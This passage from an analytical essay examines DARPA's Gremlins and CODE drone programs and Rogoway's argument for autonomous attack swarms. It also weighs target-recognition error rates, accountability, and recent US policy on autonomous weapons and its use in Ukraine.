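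The comparison does assume that the drones have somewhere to land. Far out over an ocean they may not, and any that aren't caught will be lost. Mid-air recovery therefore makes most sense for expensive payloads in places without friendly ground nearby, a much narrower use than DARPA first described.

### Rogoway's forecast

Rogoway expected much more of the program. In May 2018, soon after Dynetics won the final contract, he wrote in The War Zone's *This New Video Showing DARPA’s Master Plan For Its Gremlins Drones* that it was "all but guaranteed" that the Air Force would rush the system into service once DARPA had finished with it. He also sensibly suggested using drones near the end of their 20 flights for riskier tasks, or as weapons, since losing them then would sacrifice few remaining flights.

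He had some grounds for the forecast. Wierzbanowski said that several possible users were interested. Trade-press reports that the forum user bring_it_on reposted in *DARPA leaves flexibility for industry on Gremlins unmanned munition* describe an agreement that let Air Force intelligence officers explore how they might use such drones. The reports also quote a General Atomics manager who expected Air Force special operations to be the first customer. But Wierzbanowski also said in 2018 that DARPA was "not committed to a single organization", so it had no confirmed buyer.

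In the same article, Rogoway was excited to see Gremlins' networked drones and mixed payloads discussed in public, and took this as "indicative of what likely exists in the clandestine realm". The inference is weak because DARPA's job is to try things that the services have not yet adopted, so one would expect a public DARPA experiment whether or not a secret version existed.

Rogoway also describes an X-61A swarm that reacts instantly to its surroundings, but in March 2019 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Gremlins would not include such autonomous behaviour, "at least not yet". The drones would fly preprogrammed missions. The software for cooperation belonged to CODE, which Wierzbanowski also managed. He wanted to combine the two programs and had found interest but no funding.

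By January 2020, after the first flight, Rogoway was more careful. He called Gremlins "potentially game-changing" and "downright exciting" but did not repeat the forecast about the Air Force.

The Air Force seems not to have rushed Gremlins into service. In January 2022 Dynetics was still saying only that its three remaining drones "may be used" to show several recoveries in one flight. DARPA's program page, *Gremlins*, now lists the program as complete and does not name a service that took it over. A classified successor remains possible, but Rogoway predicted that the Air Force would adopt a system DARPA had finished proving, and by early 2022 DARPA had shown one catch.

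### Mid-air recovery after Gremlins

General Atomics kept working on the idea after losing to Dynetics. Its Sparrowhawk, which grew out of its Gremlins design, is a 500-pound drone meant to fly from another drone, such as the Reaper. The Reaper trails a cable with a ball on the end, and two arms on the Sparrowhawk close around the ball. Using a drone to make the catch would avoid putting a crew in front of the approaching Sparrowhawk. Trevithick (2021), in *C-130 Successfully Snatches Gremlins Drone In Midair*, called the Sparrowhawk a prime example of a similar design in development. By 2022 General Atomics had carried a prototype under a Reaper and rehearsed the catch with a robotic arm moving the drone, which is well short of catching one in free flight.

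The Pentagon has since put more emphasis on expendable drones, which do not need a C-130 to recover them. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to speed up large purchases of small, cheap drones, which the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* describes as disposable.

Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026) reports that the US lost dozens of Reapers over Iran. The Pentagon then asked companies for cheaper drones that could overwhelm air defences even if many were shot down. DARPA wanted much the same from Gremlins in 2015, but when many drones are shot down, there is less reason to pay to recover the rest. The Reaper losses are also a problem for Sparrowhawk, because a Reaper that has to stay farther from enemy defences to survive gives the smaller drone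 a longer flight back.

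## CODE and how much a swarm may decide for itself

DARPA finished CODE in 2019, two years before a C-130 caught its first Gremlin. CODE stands for Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment. A denied environment is airspace where an enemy can shoot at aircraft, jam their radio links or block GPS. In DARPA's tests, drones running the CODE software kept working as a group after they lost contact with their operator. Rogoway's 2016 essay bluntly answers the separate question of how much drones should be free to do in that situation, but it does not mention CODE, which was already two years old.

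### One person, several aircraft

According to DARPA's program summary page, *CODE*, most US military drones of the time needed a pilot and a sensor operator throughout the flight, with many analysts connected by data link. Ten such drones therefore needed ten crews and radio links that worked all the way to the target. If a link failed, the drone flew the last mission its operators had loaded, which was little use if the target had moved.

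DARPA wanted software that the services could add to drones they already owned. On each drone, the software would track the aircraft's condition and surroundings and share data with the others. It would then recommend a plan for the whole group, which one mission commander would approve or reject. If the enemy shot down a drone or an unexpected threat appeared, the software would plan again. The drones could carry different equipment, much as Rogoway proposed for his UCAVs, so that losing one would not end the mission.

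When the drones lost their link to the commander, they kept their existing objectives but could change how they pursued them. Jean-Charles Ledé, who managed CODE before Scott Wierzbanowski, described its tactics as plays that programmers could add to fairly easily. SCO used the same comparison for Perdix and its "distributed brain", but the Perdix drones only decided where to fly, while CODE also had to divide up attacks.

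### Real drones and simulated ones

Teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew the program's second-phase tests at China Lake. They modified the RQ-23 Tigershark, a small drone, so that CODE could control its direction, altitude, speed and sensors. GovConWire's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) Phase 2 Flight Tests* describes two real and four virtual aircraft flying together. The aircraft navigated without GPS, changed formation, found and engaged ground targets, and adapted to losses. DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) announced that Raytheon would complete the software.

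The later tests took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

| Test | Real aircraft | Virtual aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2, China Lake (announced January 2018) | 2 | 4 |
| Yuma, three-week series (announced November 2018) | up to 6 | up to 24 |
| Yuma, final demonstration (February 2019) | 6 | up to 14 |

In the three-week series, a mission commander gave the aircraft their objectives, and the aircraft searched for and engaged targets behind a simulated air-defence network, including some that appeared without warning. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that the aircraft went without communications and GPS for extended periods. They must still have exchanged some data with one another, since they kept cooperating and DARPA describes their communication as minimal. The tests are therefore better evidence of how the aircraft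 cope with losing contact with the operator than with losing contact with one another.

DARPA also reports that the aircraft pursued their objectives "without live human direction" once the link failed. On Rogoway's scale, CODE went from semi-autonomous to autonomous when the commander could no longer answer. Under a rule that a person must approve every attack, the drones would have to hold their fire at that point. DARPA does not report whether the commander had approved the simulated attacks in advance.

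Simulated aircraft let a test team "shoot down" a drone, see whether the others take over its tasks, and run the test again an hour later. Adding 24 of them to six real drones also gives the planning software many more possible assignments to sort through. But simulated drones only have problems such as a bad antenna or an iced-up wing if a programmer includes them.

The simulated targets leave a larger gap. In the final demonstration, the team switched virtual targets, threats and countermeasures on and off during four runs. This tested how the drones respond to a missile launcher once they have found it, but not how often their cameras and radars would mistake a lorry for one. Arguments about autonomous attack depend heavily on that error rate.

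DARPA (2019) acknowledged that the Tigersharks were also stand-ins, with about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft it had in mind. The testers scaled the threats to match. A group flying ten times as fast would have less time to exchange data and agree on a plan over the same distance. DARPA called the demonstration a success but published no figures for how many tasks the drones completed. Even so, CODE had gone well beyond the X-45A tests of 2005, which used two aircraft and relied on a pilot's approval.

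DARPA planned to transfer CODE to NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, later in 2019. NAVAIR had already built a library of the tested algorithms and a laboratory for working on them, and offered both to the rest of the Defense Department. Shephard Media's *The future of DARPA's CODE* reports strong interest from the military and industry. It is unclear whether any service put the software into regular use. Other programs could have used parts of it under different names, so the lack of a well-known "CODE drone" is weak evidence that the software went unused.

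### Rogoway's case for autonomous attack

Rogoway would let the swarm attack without asking an operator for approval when it faces a strong enemy, because asking takes time and adds radio traffic. For each request, the aircraft would have to send the operator at least the target's location and an image of it.

Radio traffic is a weaker reason than delay for letting the swarm decide for itself, because Rogoway's chain of directional links is meant to deal with it. If the chain worked, the swarm could request permission fairly safely, and the remaining drawback would be the delay. Delay matters much more when the target is a missile launcher, which may fire or drive away within minutes, than when it is a bridge, which can't move.

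Rogoway describes autonomy as a series of levels. At the lowest level, people choose a fixed target, and the aircraft decides only how to get past the defences. At the next level, it may attack a radar that threatens it. At the highest level, it compares what its sensors detect with stored images and 3D models to find targets that pose no threat to it. It would attack only inside free-fire zones that mission planners had selected beforehand.

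Rogoway defends all this by pointing to cruise missiles, which have flown without a person in control for decades. The comparison works well for the lowest step, where people have picked the target, but is much less convincing for the highest, where they have picked only a type of target and an area. His best reply is that some advanced land-attack and anti-ship missiles already do some of their own targeting, and that people would still draw the zone. That makes the difference one of degree, but it is still a big difference, because a missile attacks once, while a UCAV might circle for hours and attack several times as people and vehicles moved below. During that time, the planners' knowledge of who was in the zone would become increasingly out of date.

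A Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, recounts that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew without a link to them, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the operators chose a category of target, not a victim. The case shows how much depends on where a drone is allowed to search, because a petrol station with civilians nearby is a terrible place to let it look for targets. It is weak evidence about whether software can recognise targets, since an ordinary cruise missile can also hit a building on its way.

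#### Mistakes that repeat

The aircraft in a swarm would probably run much the same software, so a decoy that fooled one could fool them all. The mistake would also spread through the shared picture to aircraft that had never seen the object.

Rogoway's swarm has some protection against this, because several aircraft can examine a target from different angles. Suppose each aircraft mistakes a certain kind of lorry for a missile launcher once in 100 times. If the errors are independent, two aircraft will both be wrong only once in 10,000 times. But if they share software that misidentifies the lorry because of its appearance, the second aircraft will usually repeat the first one's mistake, and both will still be wrong close to once in 100 times. Using different sensors and separately developed recognition software would help, as would testing the swarm against people who are trying to fool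 it.

People can also be wrong together, so human approval doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former Army Ranger Ray Ramos describes a case from Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place, so he authorised fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded.

Ramos nevertheless wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, with software to flag contradictions in the evidence. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. This supports Rogoway's case for swarms that fight other aircraft more than his case for swarms that attack missile batteries, which an enemy can park in a town.

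#### Mistakes in a major war

Rogoway writes that in a war against a country nearly as strong as the United States, a mistaken strike would be "the last thing we will be worrying about". He admits this may sound callous, but thinks the stakes would be too high to hold back a weapon that could win.

Commanders would still have military reasons to worry about it, because a mistaken strike wastes a weapon and may kill their own troops, as nearly happened with Ramos. The law of war, including the duty to verify a target before attacking it, also applies in large wars.

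A better defence of Rogoway's position is that caution also leads to deaths. If autonomous swarms destroyed an enemy's air defences sooner, they might shorten the war and prevent more deaths than their mistakes caused. That could be true, but nobody can judge it without knowing how often the swarm would attack the wrong thing, which CODE's virtual targets could not show.

It is also hard to say who would be responsible for a mistake. Some lawyers hold that commanders remain responsible for the weapons they launch and for the precautions they take beforehand. Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that international criminal law requires intent tied to a particular attack. Commanders whose jammed drone killed someone in a way they could not have foreseen would probably escape prosecution, and nobody could check what the drone had detected. Rogoway's reusable UCAVs could lessen that last problem, because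 those that returned could bring back their sensor recordings. Investigators might then learn what went wrong, though not necessarily whom to punish. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty that puts enforceable duties on states and makes the companies that build the weapons liable.

#### Rivals

Rogoway also argues that America's potential enemies worry far less about the morality of robotic warfare and will build these weapons regardless. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper, supports him on Russia. CSIS judges that Russia, with its V2U, has come closest to a fully autonomous drone, and has done so without the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries observe. But CSIS is inconsistent about how close Russia has come, saying in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

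Competition with Russia is a good reason for the United States to develop and test autonomous weapons, but a much weaker reason to accept as many mistakes as Russia does. Governments could also agree on common limits, and a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026 was due to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The following month, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argued for banning autonomous weapons that target people. Rogoway writes mainly about attacking radars, missile batteries and aircraft, so such a ban might leave much of his swarm legal, even though people operate those targets.

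### What US policy allows

The Pentagon does not ban autonomous weapons. Its main policy on them is Directive 3000.09, which Ash Carter issued in 2012 as deputy defense secretary. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Its guidelines are meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. Under the policy, a weapon counts as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself. CODE's drones did this in simulation when they attacked unexpected targets without live direction.

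Senior officials oversee the development, testing and use of such weapons, with some exceptions. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the rules to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can hardly judge how strict the rules are. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 version did not radically change the policy and called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical problems.

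The rules may soon change, because a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defense secretary on 5 June 2026 to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could endanger US troops and allies. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Shorter testing would be especially risky for swarms because one undiscovered fault could affect every aircraft.

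CSIS wants the new version to cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, as well as drones and missiles. This would suit a swarm, where the decision to attack may come from software spread over several aircraft, some unarmed. Just Security prefers to tighten the existing definitions, because people often use "semi-autonomous", "autonomous" and similar terms interchangeably.

Congress may also set limits. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep lethal force under human authority, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association, but a panel's approval does not make them law.

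The Pentagon is preparing to buy and use many more drones. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing office, started with $225 million in late 2025 and that its fiscal 2027 budget request was about $54 billion, some 240 times as much.

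### Robotic wingmen

The Air Force is now preparing to buy combat drones of the kind Rogoway ranked second. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) will accompany crewed fighters and take tasks from their pilots. Rogoway called this "tethering" and argued that it mostly moved the control station from the ground into a cockpit. The pilot could use a short directional link, which is harder to jam than a satellite connection, but would still have to direct the drone. The drone would also serve that pilot's needs rather than those of a larger swarm. Rogoway thought tethering was useful but "not even close" to a replacement for an autonomous swarm.

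Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* describes plans to fly CCAs with crewed aircraft in 2026 and to have an F-22 control a stand-in drone. The Air Force also aimed to choose both the aircraft and the autonomy software for production by the end of the year. Live in the Future's *$997 Million Buys 30 AI Fighter Drones or 2 Million FPV Kamikazes* puts the first production request at $997 million. If that money covers 30 aircraft and nothing else, each would cost about $33 million.

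Rogoway was right that the Air Force would need uncrewed combat aircraft, but it is buying them to help its fighter pilots. Moscioni (2025) defends that arrangement in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*. The two positions are closer than the title suggests, since Rogoway expected the same UCAV to work in a swarm at the start of a war and beside crewed fighters later. Because the Air Force chooses the software separately from the airframe, it could also give the drones more independence without replacing them, though whether it does will depend as much on policy as on engineering.

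### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Ukraine used ten autonomous drones against Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, apparently in a one-off test. The drones killed at least two soldiers, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks this was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed anyone. People chose the area and launched the drones, and AI identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. The test was very close to Rogoway's free-fire zone, although he had large, stealthy jets in mind.

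Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the ten drones a swarm but does not report whether they shared information or divided up the targets. If each one attacked whatever it found, they were autonomous but not a swarm. Two specialists writing in War on the Rocks say they have seen no true drone swarming anywhere. They exclude drones that follow a leader, and even 100 drones under one operator, because they expect a swarm to solve problems as a single unit with no single point of failure. That test is stricter than sharing data and dividing tasks, but it shows how loosely people use the word.

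CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. A typical strike by one small drone still takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine, but most drones still need a constant radio link, the problem DARPA set out to solve with CODE in 2014.
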